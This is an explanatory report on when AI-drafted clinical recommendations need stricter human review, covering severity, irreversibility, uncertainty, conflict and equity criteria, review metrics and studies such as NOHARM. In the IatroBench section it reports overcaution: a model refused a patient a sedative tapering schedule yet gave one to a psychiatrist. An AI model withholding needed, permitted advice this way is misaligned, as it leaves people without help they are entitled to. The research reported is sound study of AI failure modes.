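# When AI clinical recommendations need stricter review: harm severity, irreversibility, uncertainty, conflict and equity

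## What a verification trigger is and where the criteria come from

Hospitals have begun to use large language models, AI systems that generate text in answer to a prompt, to draft diagnoses, triage decisions and treatment plans. Clinicians then have to decide which drafts need more than a quick look. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes an oncology service where such a system drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidney function is declining. The draft is plausible, but it may not reflect the hospital's own protocol, a recent dose change or the trend in the patient's laboratory values. Suppose it uses last week's creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail) and today's value is much higher. If the kidneys clear the drug, the drafted dose is now too large. Cell-killing cancer drugs generally have a narrow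 usable dose range, and dosing errors can threaten the patient's life (*Cancer-Chemotherapy-Related Regimen Checks Performed by Pharmacists of General Hospitals*).

The closest test of AI dosing for patients with failing kidneys used antibiotics, not chemotherapy. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of six AI systems on three cases between July and September 2025. One patient was a 60 kg woman whose creatinine had doubled in a day, from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL. Mean concordance with the doses the investigators had worked out from the literature was 63%, ranging from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, which is built for clinicians. When one investigator asked the same system the same question three times, the daily dose sometimes stayed the same but in the worst case varied elevenfold. On average, 37% of the systems' answers included an acknowledgement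 of uncertainty.

Those were free models from mid-2025, working without a hospital protocol, so the figures are better evidence of the kind of error to expect than of how often a current system would make it. Constraining the model to a written protocol seems to help. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, a model with the institution's rules in its prompt followed them closely in simulated cases, and refining the prompt substantially reduced clinically significant errors. The error rate for a chemotherapy draft in a real clinic is still unknown.

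### Triggers, alerts, signatures and bans

A verification trigger is a predefined condition under which someone must check an AI recommendation more strictly before anyone acts on it. For the patient above, the condition might be that the AI proposes a dose of a cytotoxic drug and creatinine has risen by more than a set amount since the last cycle. Because the hospital sets the condition in advance, the extra check does not depend on a tired oncologist becoming suspicious.

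The underlying concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on decision-support software from January 2026, this bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because nothing prompted them to. The recommendations themselves can fail in the same two ways. The drafted overdose is an error of commission because it recommends a wrong action. If the draft had given a defensible dose but no advice to repeat the creatinine before the infusion, it would have contained an error of omission, because it left out a needed action. Omissions are harder to build triggers for, since there may be no recommendation for the trigger's condition to apply to.

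Once a trigger fires, the recommendation can be escalated, which means it moves to a stricter level of review, up to a second reviewer or a team. A second review is an assessment by a qualified person other than the clinician first responsible, here perhaps an oncology pharmacist. The pharmacist should work out the dose without relying on the oncologist's figure. This is apparently rare in practice. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observational data in which about 1% of nurses' double checks were fully independent. The reviewer then signs an attestation, a statement of what they checked, what they decided and why. The clinician can also override the AI's dose, which means rejecting or changing it. The audit log keeps a time-stamped record of the whole sequence.

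A verification trigger applies to an AI recommendation and the decision that depends on it. It requires a check but doesn't supply the answer. The drug-interaction alerts prescribers already know instead supply a medical fact about the content of an order, whoever or whatever wrote it. The alert software compares the drugs ordered, and facts about the patient, with approved labelling or other established sources. One of the FDA's examples is a notice that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker. The chemotherapy draft could pass every drug-interaction check and still meet several verification triggers.

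Pan and colleagues add that conventional alerts follow rules specified in advance, whereas a generative system's output can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of its information or an update to the model. A list of known bad combinations will not cover this variation. Alerts and verification triggers can still work together, for instance when an alert fires a trigger by contradicting the AI's recommendation.

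Under universal sign-off, by contrast, a clinician approves every AI output, and every output gets the same scrutiny. US regulation assumes something similar as a minimum. Decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device only if, among other conditions, it enables clinicians to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Triggers add further review to that minimum. Pan and colleagues require a physician's signature on all clinically consequential decisions and use triggers to identify those that need more than a signature. The idea of matching oversight to need is common in AI governance. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, likewise holds that different tools need different levels of human oversight.

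A trigger changes what has to happen before the drug reaches the patient but leaves the AI draft on the screen, whereas a ban would remove the draft altogether.

### Chemotherapy had such rules before AI

Oncology used verification triggers before generative AI. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals* (2014), 94 of 97 hospitals with usable answers required a double check before staff gave chemotherapy by injection or infusion, and 73 required one for oral chemotherapy. These triggers work by category, so the type of drug determines whether a check is required and nobody has to assess the individual patient.

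The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the Oncology Nursing Society have rules that are more specific to individual cases. ASCO's *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024) require each organisation to have a policy for "exception orders", which depart from the standard regimen, for example by exceeding its dose. The policy must require a supporting reference, authorisation by a second licensed practitioner, or both. The health record must include the reason for the exception and state which changes in the patient's clinical values prompt staff to confirm or recalculate a dose. The standards also require four separate verifications for every injected or infused treatment, the first before preparation and the last at the bedside, regardless of the patient's risk.

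These checks might not catch the outdated creatinine. The first of the four verifications covers the dose calculation and its variables, but a nurse who repeats the calculation with the creatinine value printed on the order will get the AI's answer again. The recalculation rule is more likely to catch the error, provided that somebody has set a threshold and looks at the new value.

The evidence for these standards is thinner than their detail might suggest. Siegel, LeFebvre and colleagues (2024), in the full paper of the same title, report that their search found 5,248 publications, of which 227 met the eligibility criteria, including 10 randomised trials. They judged few of these sufficiently relevant, so the expert panel relied on informal consensus, expert opinion and publications suggested by its members. The best-established standards similar to the verification trigger therefore rest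 largely on professional judgement, which makes the lack of trials a weaker objection to newer proposals.

### Four dimensions, or five criteria

Pan and colleagues carry this kind of rule over to AI output. Their broader subject is physician "resilience", by which they mean the capacity to keep exercising safe, independent clinical judgement while working with systems that may be wrong. They drew on five areas of research: resilience engineering, clinical reasoning, the management of decision-support software, AI governance, and the evidence on automation bias and loss of skill. From these they picked out recurrent risks and matched safeguards to them. For triggers, they propose that institutions use a matrix with four dimensions:

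- the severity of the clinical harm if the recommendation is wrong;
- the irreversibility of the action that follows, together with its time criticality, the degree to which delay itself harms the patient;
- the intensity of uncertainty or conflict, which takes in model uncertainty, poorly sourced claims, and disagreement between the AI and the clinician;
- equity sensitivity, meaning that algorithmic bias could plausibly distort this type of decision or decisions about this group of patients.

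A case's position in the matrix determines the response. Reversible tasks with little uncertainty call for brief verification. Higher-tier triggers call for independent reasoning by the clinician and an explicit attestation. Pan and colleagues reserve escalation and second review for cases of high severity, irreversibility, time criticality, substantial uncertainty, conflict with the clinician's judgement *or* an equity-sensitive context. Read literally, the "or" means that any one of these is enough, so the chemotherapy dose would easily qualify, but so would much of ordinary hospital medicine. The framework gives no scale or cut-off for any dimension. Each service line may set its own thresholds, as long as the logic stays explicit, auditable and periodically recalibrated.

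The third dimension combines the AI system's uncertainty and its disagreement with the clinician, which are better kept separate. A system can be confident while contradicting the oncologist, or unsure of a dose that the oncologist thinks is right. If a hospital averaged the two into one score, high confidence could offset a sharp disagreement, even though the disagreement is most useful when the system is confident and wrong.

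Uncertainty and conflict also become visible at different times. Software can detect a missing creatinine value or a low confidence score before anyone reads the draft. Detecting conflict requires comparing the draft with a guideline, the patient's documented goals, or a view the physician has already formed. An oncologist who reads the AI's dose before forming a view, and then finds it reasonable, has no conflict to report, so the trigger is not activated. The remedies differ too, since uncertainty about kidney function calls for a new blood test, while a dispute over the dose calls for a third person to settle it. Pan and colleagues partly recognise this distinction. They list uncertainty and conflict separately when they say what warrants a second review, and they give conflict with guidelines, patient goals or physician judgement its own escalation pathway. Splitting the dimension gives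 five criteria: harm severity, irreversibility with time criticality, uncertainty, conflict, and equity sensitivity.

Other schemes from 2026 partly overlap with this list. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts applications into four risk levels by how severe and how direct the harm of an error would be, and puts time-critical actions in the top level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* includes the reversibility and clinical impact of failure among its five dimensions. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, by a separate group (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), suggests three responses to AI exercise advice (release with standard safeguards, confirmation by a professional, escalation or referral). It bases the choice on bodily risk, clinical ambiguity, the user's vulnerability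 and the likelihood that the user will act on the advice directly. All three schemes consider severity in some form. This is mild support for the criteria at best, because the exercise scheme is as conceptual as the matrix, and agreement among people who read much the same literature does not test the criteria.

### The automation scope of practice

Besides triggers, Pan and colleagues use the automation scope of practice (ASoP), which sorts clinical tasks into four tiers by how much an institution may delegate to AI. These tiers are separate from the lower and higher tiers of triggers. A single oncology visit can include tasks from all four ASoP tiers.

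| ASoP tier | Task in the chemotherapy case | What the AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-delegable | Setting the chemotherapy dose | Provide information or options only | The physician decides and attests; a second reviewer joins if the case is high-stakes or contested |
| 1: assistive | Summarising earlier laboratory results | Extract and summarise from defined sources | The clinician checks accuracy, dates and omissions |
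| 2: supervised analytic | Flagging that the kidneys may require a different dose | Flag the concern or draft options | The clinician, with a pharmacist where relevant, checks history, laboratory trends and contraindications |
| 3: conditionally delegated | Scheduling follow-up blood tests under a protocol | Recommend or start predefined steps | The institution sets the rules and monitors afterwards; staff step in if the patient's status changes or data are missing |

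Tier 3 covers low-risk work that can proceed under preset rules, tier 2 covers riskier work done under supervision, and tier 0 covers the riskiest work. For the patient with failing kidneys, the most important boundary is between tiers 0 and 2, and it depends on the form of the output. "Kidney function has fallen, check the dose" is a tier 2 flag. A specific milligram figure for tomorrow's infusion bears on a tier 0 decision, where the AI may provide only information or options. It is unclear whether a single drafted dose, as in the oncology example, counts as an option when no alternatives are given.

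Assigning a task takes four steps. The institution first breaks the workflow into task units, as in the table. It gives each unit an initial tier based on clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, time criticality, and how much the task depends on the physician's judgement of context. It then applies the verification triggers to check whether the task needs stricter review. Finally, it applies authority rules that specify who may use the output, who must supervise those users or sign the attestation, and when a case goes to a second reviewer. The chemotherapy dose is at tier 0 after the first two steps. Because tier 0 is already the strictest, the institution uses the triggers to decide whether the oncologist's attestation is enough or the pharmacist must also review the dose.

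Risk and time criticality enter this procedure twice, in the initial tier and again among the triggers. The tier is probably meant to apply to the task in general (chemotherapy dosing for any patient) and the trigger to this patient today. But Pan and colleagues blur that distinction by letting the tier change. A task moves to a more restrictive tier when the patient is clinically unstable, when input data are incomplete or unreliable, when the output falls outside the use for which the institution validated the model, when the recommendation affects vulnerable or underserved groups, or when the consequences of error are hard to reverse. For example, automatic scheduling of the blood tests might lose its tier 3 status if the patient deteriorates overnight. Most of these conditions restate the trigger criteria. Only conflict has no counterpart, which makes sense because it can arise only once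 there is a recommendation to disagree with.

Pan and colleagues describe their framework as normative and concept-driven. They built it from the literature without collecting data or running a formal expert consensus process, so it lacks even the panel process behind the chemotherapy standards. They have no prospective evidence on workflow, clinician acceptance, patient outcomes or unintended consequences, and they present the tier assignments as examples for local adaptation. They also warn that triggers applied too broadly could delay urgent care and add to alert fatigue, and that hospitals short of staff or digital infrastructure may struggle to run the system. They advise adopters to begin with small pilots and monitor them.

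### Trigger rate, capture rate and yield

For a pilot, Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often clinicians override the AI or bypass a safeguard, whether they follow the triggers and sign the attestations, how long triggered decisions take, and how much burden clinicians report. These measures mostly show whether people follow the procedure, not whether the triggers pick the right recommendations. Three simple proportions are more useful for judging that.

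The trigger rate is the share of all recommendations that a trigger escalates. The capture rate is the share of all wrong recommendations that it escalates. The yield is the share of escalated recommendations that are in fact wrong. (Readers who know diagnostic testing will recognise the capture rate as sensitivity and the yield as positive predictive value.)

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 AI recommendations, 60 are wrong. A trigger escalates 200 of the 1,000, including 42 of the wrong ones.

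| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 42 | 158 | 200 |
| Not escalated | 18 | 782 | 800 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The trigger rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. The capture rate is 42/60, or 70%. The yield is 42/200, or 21%, so reviewers see nearly four sound recommendations for every wrong one. The 800 unescalated recommendations still contain 18 errors, a rate of 2.25%. A random selection of 200 recommendations would be expected to include 12 wrong ones, so the trigger finds 3.5 times as many errors as chance would.

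The three measures are linked by the underlying error rate:

yield = capture rate × error rate ÷ trigger rate

In this example, the yield is 0.70 × 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.21, or 21%. If a hospital's AI system improves and errors fall from 60 to 20 per 1,000 recommendations, while the trigger rate and capture rate stay the same, the yield drops to 7%. Patients are safer, but reviewers now check 186 sound recommendations to find 14 faulty ones, and their attention may suffer.

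The capture rate is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires knowing about errors that nobody escalated. With an error rate of 2.25% among unescalated recommendations, a reviewer who rechecked a random 100 of them would expect to find about two errors. Reviewers may also miss errors that are escalated. If they recognised only half of the 42 captured errors, 39 of the original 60 would still reach patients. All three measures also count every error equally, so a trigger that caught 42 of the 60 errors would have the same figures whether the 18 it missed were trivial slips or chemotherapy overdoses.

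## Harm severity: how bad a wrong recommendation would be

Harm severity is how bad the harm would be if an AI recommendation were wrong and someone acted on it. Because this definition assumes an error, severity does not depend on how often the AI makes one. A system that gets 999 of 1,000 chemotherapy doses right still makes high-severity recommendations, because the one wrong dose could kill a patient. Another system might garble half of its appointment letters without making any high-severity recommendations. A hospital weighing severity against the cost of review also needs the error rate, as a separate number.

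The severity of potential harm also differs from how defensible a recommendation is. An unjustified test may be clinically unacceptable but do almost no harm, and a defensible treatment can still carry real risk. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores clinical validity and potential harm separately.

### Worst credible outcome or expected outcome

The same wrong recommendation can harm one patient and leave another unharmed, so a rater has to decide which outcome to score. Suppose an AI system wrongly advises against an electrocardiogram (ECG) for 100 patients with chest pain. Four have untreated heart attacks and are severely harmed, while the other 96 are unharmed. The system also wrongly recommends a skin cream to 100 other patients, all of whom get a mild rash.

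Rating by expected outcome means averaging over the patients, which requires a weight for each level of harm. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, count a mild harm as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. With those weights the missing ECG scores 0.04 × 24 = 0.96 and the cream scores 1.00, so the cream comes out slightly worse. Rating by the worst credible outcome makes the missing ECG severe and the cream mild. (Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave stable rankings of AI systems, not because anyone had judged one severe harm equal to 24 mild ones.)

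The worst credible outcome seems the better basis for rating severity when the rating triggers an extra check. The check exists mainly to prevent rare disasters, and nobody has reliable outcome probabilities for an individual patient. Chen and colleagues rate severity this way, while Pan and colleagues leave the choice open.

This method can inflate severity ratings. Almost any antibiotic can cause a fatal allergic reaction, so without some limit nearly every prescription would count as severe. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a credible route to serious harm in the particular patient and exclude theoretical worst cases. Applying this limit still depends heavily on the rater's judgment.

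### Harm classes and the people who apply them

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts patient-safety incidents into five classes of harm in its *International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009). The right-hand column below applies these classes to a chemotherapy overdose.

| WHO class | Meaning, in short | Possible result of the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no treatment needed | Blood counts fall no further than usual |
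| Mild | Mild symptoms, with minimal or short-lived harm; at most extra observation or minor treatment | A few more days of nausea and an extra blood test |
| Moderate | Symptoms that require further treatment or a longer stay, or long-term harm | An infection that needs antibiotics in hospital |
| Severe | Symptoms that require life-saving or major treatment, a shortened life, or major long-term harm | Septic shock and intensive care |
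| Death | The incident probably caused death or brought it forward | The patient dies of the infection |

The WHO wrote these classes for incidents that had already happened, but a trigger for stricter review requires harm to be rated in advance. Chen and colleagues adapt the idea into four levels of foreseeable harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and call a decision "potentially unsafe" at level 2 or above. Level 3 includes death, permanent disability and irreversible organ injury. Grouping these outcomes makes little difference to a trigger, because a hospital would presumably want the same check for all of them.

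Wu and colleagues combine the WHO definitions with a 9-point scale for whether an action's benefit outweighs its harm. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, 8 moderate harm and 7 mild harm. A rating of 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, 2 moderate harm and 3 mild harm. Ratings from 4 to 6 are equivocal and have no harm class. Three physicians rate each action without seeing one another's scores, and an error counts as severe only if all three rate it severe; otherwise it drops one class.

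They report that their experts agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they define agreement loosely, as three scores within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though one physician has called the omission mild, another moderate and the third severe. On 84% of actions, a stricter measure, all three gave the same score or only one differed, by a single point.

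Chen and colleagues found much weaker agreement. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 AI errors. Their agreement on whether an error carried moderate or severe potential harm was 0.16 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the main study, three annotators rated each decision. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, was 0.23 for the harm scale and 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable. Senior physicians had to settle 23% of the decisions, most often because the harm ratings were two or more levels apart.

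The two studies are hard to compare. Raw percentages look higher than chance-corrected statistics, and the rating tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues' raters, mostly specialists, judged one action at a time, while Chen and colleagues' annotators judged whole decisions, including what was missing from them. Judging whole decisions is closer to what a hospital reviewer would do. If a harm rating of "moderate or worse" triggers stricter review, whether a recommendation gets that review may depend heavily on who rates it.

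Using software to rate harm severity doesn't obviously help. The language model that Chen and colleagues used as a judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. The physicians gave a lower severity rating to 71% of the decisions that the model rated severe.

### Lists made in advance

A hospital can avoid much of this disagreement by having a committee rate whole categories once, instead of rating each recommendation separately. High-alert medication lists are the standard example. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, defines high-alert medications as drugs that carry a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. Errors with these drugs, which include insulin, opioids and blood thinners, are not necessarily more common, so the lists are based on how severe an error would be, not how likely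 it is. Hospitals require double checks for chemotherapy for the same reason, and a hospital could list procedures in the same way.

A list of high-risk drugs is easy to apply because software only has to match a name, and it can flag a draft before anyone reads it. But the method is crude, so it flags a routine insulin dose that has not changed for years and misses ibuprofen, which is harmless for most people but risky for a patient with failing kidneys.

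A list of high-alert drugs is harder to apply consistently when the rule depends on context. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, used ISMP's 2021 list for community and outpatient care to score six small language models' answers to 200 patient questions. A listed drug counted only if the answer gave an instruction, dose, contraindication or interaction involving it, so three AI judges had to interpret the context. Their agreement was fair to good on four of the six risk categories, including doses and urgency, but only 0.19 on high-alert drugs and 0.31 on overconfident claims. Physicians might agree more often, but flagging every recommendation that names a listed drug is at least predictable.

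Such a trigger should cover stopping a drug as well as starting one. Doshi's example of the highest severity is an instruction to stop taking insulin. He also cites research in which clotting events rose from 1.0 to 21.6 per 100 patient-years when patients interrupted direct oral anticoagulants, a type of blood thinner.

### How often AI advice could cause severe harm

The largest body of severity ratings for AI recommendations comes from NOHARM, a benchmark Wu and colleagues built from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient. The researchers selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients. They added ten variants of each case that differed in ways that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

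Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and the researchers condensed these into 4,249 distinct options. Three physicians rated each option, producing 12,747 expert annotations in the benchmark. A separate AI grader matches each system's free-text advice to the rated options. It agreed with physicians on these matches about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

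The current version of the paper reports tests from May and June 2026. Its main comparison covers 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. All systems did worse on the variants than on the original cases, even though the correct advice was the same.

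Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. This "do nothing" comparator had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. This matters when setting triggers for review because review takes time, and patients go without a recommendation while they wait. But the cases were mostly low-urgency outpatient problems, so the 37% reflects the potential harm of never acting and is weak evidence about the harm of a delay of an hour or a day.

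The rates measure potential harm against a rubric, and actual injuries would be fewer. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which both physicians and models may leave out because the question doesn't seem to call for them. But an error counts as severe only if all three raters call it severe, so the count misses some serious errors.

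The same paper reports a randomised crossover study of 101 physicians in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions: conventional resources without AI, a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and any resource they liked. The researchers scored the resulting 606 plans with the NOHARM rubric, giving more weight to errors with worse consequences. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was larger between physicians who used AI and those who did not, but that comparison wasn't randomised, so AI use may have been more common among better physicians or on easier cases.

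The gains were modest. Physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. Their plans scored below those of leading models working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they used it. So some omissions occur after the AI has given its advice, and a review trigger based only on the AI's output will miss them.

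### When the dangerous part is missing

Over 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made on NOHARM were omissions. This is the main difficulty with using severity as a criterion, because a trigger that scores the stated recommendation can't score a needed action that was left out.

One NOHARM case shows both kinds of error. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with protective drugs. A severity trigger could easily catch that recommendation. The plan, as the paper abbreviates it, also omitted a referral to an allergist, which GPT-5.5's stronger answer marked as urgent. If Gemini had only advised monitoring her vital signs, the text would have looked harmless, but the referral would still have been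 missing.

Chen and colleagues found that omissions were still the most common failure in hospital care, though they made up a smaller share. Of the failures that physicians identified in AI decisions for cardiology inpatients, 42% were omitted time-critical actions and 15% were premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early). The share of omissions may be lower partly because the study counted an omission as unacceptable only if the action was due at that point or the AI explicitly declined it.

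*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) studied omissions in 3,600 responses from six models to 60 clinical scenarios, written so that the right answer conflicts with a model's likely caution. In one scenario, a patient who takes a high daily dose of alprazolam, a sedative, has ten days of pills left and no doctor who will prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose but gave one when a psychiatrist asked. Models therefore sometimes omit advice they are able to give, and what the same system omits may depend on who is asking. Because the scenarios were designed to provoke this behaviour, the results don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

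One way to judge how bad a wrong recommendation would be is to rate the patient's problem before looking at the AI's advice. Gringras does something similar when he weights his scenarios by clinical stakes, from 1.0 where caution is correct to 4.0 for emergencies in which minutes matter. A trigger built this way would send all AI advice about sudden chest pain, for example, to stricter review, even if the advice itself were bland.

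The do-nothing comparator gives a rough idea of what this could achieve. Doing nothing involves no errors of commission, so 37% of the NOHARM cases must include at least one action whose omission all three raters considered severe. A trigger that escalated exactly those cases would capture every severe omission at a trigger rate of 37%. Its yield of severe errors would be at most 66% for the worst system (24.6 ÷ 37) and at most 8% for the best (2.9 ÷ 37).

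No hospital could build that trigger, because it requires experts to rate every possible action for each patient. A real trigger would have to use something simpler, such as urgency. A trigger based on urgency would probably have missed many of these cases, because they came from routine outpatient questions.

The alternative is to list the actions the advice should include and check for gaps. Gringras lists six to eight critical actions for each scenario, and an AI evaluator grades each as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. In a subset of the scenarios, five models' answers to physicians covered 82% of the actions likely to provoke caution and 73% of the others, with partial hits counted as half. Any miss could trigger stricter review.

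An overall judgement seems to be a poor substitute for going through the items. The evaluator that worked through the checklist found some omission harm in 551 responses that a second AI judge had also scored overall. The second judge gave 477 of them (86.6%) a score of zero. The checklist evaluator may have been wrong in some of these cases, since it was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and two physicians who used the second judge's rubric agreed with that judge about as well as with each other. Gringras blames that rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal that directs the user to practical help. The checklist evaluator was also inconsistent, labelling 329 responses as covering all critical actions even though it had marked at least one action as missed in 98 of them. A trigger should therefore use the item grades and ignore the evaluator's summary.

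Checklists are also harder to use in practice than in these studies, because choosing the right one can depend on knowing the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' physicians wrote a rubric for each disease, listing the tests and treatments it calls for, when they are due and what could happen without them. The judge received the rubric for the patient's documented final diagnosis, which a hospital doesn't yet know when it uses the AI's advice. If the AI mistakes a heart attack for heartburn and the software retrieves the heartburn checklist, the advice may pass. It would be safer to attach the checklist to the presenting problem, so that every patient with chest pain needs an ECG whatever the AI has concluded. The checklist also needs a deadline for each action, or the trigger will fire every day for a test that can wait until next month.

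Two other measures reduce omissions without a checklist. Wu and colleagues found that asking general models for complete advice improved their scores, although the same prompt made the clinical tools worse. Having a different model review the draft was on average 2.6 percentage points better than self-review. That benefit depended on a strong final reviewer, and some combinations of models did not help.

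Of these options, a checklist for the presenting problem looks the most promising, at least for common and dangerous problems where clinicians can agree on its contents. Scoring the situation could cover the other problems. None of the three studies used either method to decide which recommendations a person should review, so the methods' capture rates in practice are unknown.

### Severity changes during a hospital stay

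A single rating also becomes outdated as the patient's condition changes. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases step by step, of which 96 were cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 came from a US hospital database and 108 were teaching cases. At each checkpoint, the AI was given only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests and treatment and say whether the patient should stay. A language model scored every decision for validity and potential harm, and clinicians rated a sample of 300 complete sequences to correct the model's figures.

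At the Chinese hospital, 55.2% of the sequences that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm, and 24.8% included at least one that was clinically unacceptable. The share with a potentially harmful decision was 76.2% for the US admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases, where the researchers ran only four of the seven AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest general model in the study, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital sequences, but 35.2% of those included a potentially harmful decision. The raters agreed poorly about harm, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Even so, a good record on final diagnoses is weak grounds for exempting a system's earlier recommendations from review.

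At the Chinese hospital, 23% of decisions at admission and 29% at the last checkpoint before the final decision carried moderate or severe potential harm, so the risk did not fall as evidence accumulated. A review trigger that runs only at admission would miss the later harmful decisions.

Chen and colleagues then tested how the AI responds to objections. They took 150 sequences up to the AI's first apparent error and let the same system continue with different kinds of feedback. One version only told it to reconsider, while another stated the problem, the corrected action and the clinical reason.

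| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next checkpoint | New, unrelated and potentially harmful problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection did almost nothing to fix the errors. A correction with reasons fixed most of them, and it worked equally well as a structured form or as ordinary prose. But new problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after a correction with reasons than after a bare rejection (95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new potentially harmful problem.

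This may be partly because the systems kept relying on a correction after the evidence had changed. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction with reasons, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. For example, an AI system that accepted a corrected chemotherapy dose based on Monday's creatinine might still defend that dose on Wednesday, when the patient's kidney function has worsened further.

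The experiment tests physician oversight only indirectly, because a language model drafted the corrections and annotators considered only 72% of them clinically valid. The physicians' ratings also confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases, although Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in those cases alone. This supports a fairly modest rule for triggers, that a corrected recommendation should go through the severity check again when new results arrive, even if a reviewer has already approved it.

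## Irreversibility and time pressure: whether the harm can be undone and whether review can wait

A correction helps the patient only if it arrives in time to change something. Once the chemotherapy has been infused, a pharmacist who discovers the outdated creatinine result can arrange closer monitoring and supportive care, but can't undo the infusion. If the AI had drafted the dose of a daily tablet instead, and the pharmacist had found the error on the second day, the patient would have taken one wrong dose.

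### Actions, harms and missed opportunities

An action is irreversible if nobody can stop or withdraw it once it has happened, such as giving an injection or removing an organ. A harm is irreversible if the patient will not recover from it even with the best available treatment. A missed opportunity is irreversible if the benefit of acting now will not be available later.

Whether a decision can be reversed is a separate question from whether its harm can be. A patient can stop taking a tablet at any time, but stopping won't restore hearing that the drug has destroyed. A doctor can't take back an injection, but an antidote may prevent lasting harm. A doctor who withholds treatment can start it an hour later, but if the patient was having a stroke, the brain tissue that died during that hour won't recover.

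Pan and colleagues define their dimension as the irreversibility of the "downstream action", but they also place tasks with potentially irreversible *harm* in tier 0, the strictest tier. Harm seems the better basis for a trigger because the patient has to live with it. The action still matters because it determines how much time a reviewer has to intervene. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, and one way to measure it is by how much of the loss would remain if someone noticed the error promptly and did everything possible to correct it.

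Irreversibility is separate from severity, as these four errors illustrate:

| | The patient can recover fully | The loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | An overdose of digoxin, a heart drug, with the antidote at hand | Removal of the healthy kidney instead of the diseased one |
| Minor | A mild rash from a skin cream | A small scar from an unnecessary skin biopsy |

Harm scales tend to blur the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm. The WHO's "severe" class, for instance, includes both harm that requires life-saving treatment, after which a patient may recover completely, and major long-term harm.

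The scar is permanent but hardly justifies a second reviewer. Read literally, Pan and colleagues' rule would allow one, because irreversibility alone is enough for escalation. A more sensible rule would also require some minimum severity. The digoxin overdose can be reversed only if someone recognises it and gives the antidote soon enough. According to the FDA, software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin toxicity and indicates the antidote supports time-critical decisions.

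### The argument for reviewing first

The standard argument for caution before irreversible acts comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed the choice between developing a resource and preserving it. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who leave the forest standing can still build the road next year, but they can't get the forest back once they have built the road.

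The ability to wait and learn therefore has a value of its own. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. (Many economists simply call it option value.)

Applied to an AI recommendation, the argument looks roughly like this:

1. The recommendation may be wrong.
2. Acting on it now rules out the alternative, whereas waiting keeps both choices available.
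3. A review could reveal the error, and the clinician would then decide differently.
4. The delay costs less than this chance to change course is worth.
5. **So:** the review should come before the action.

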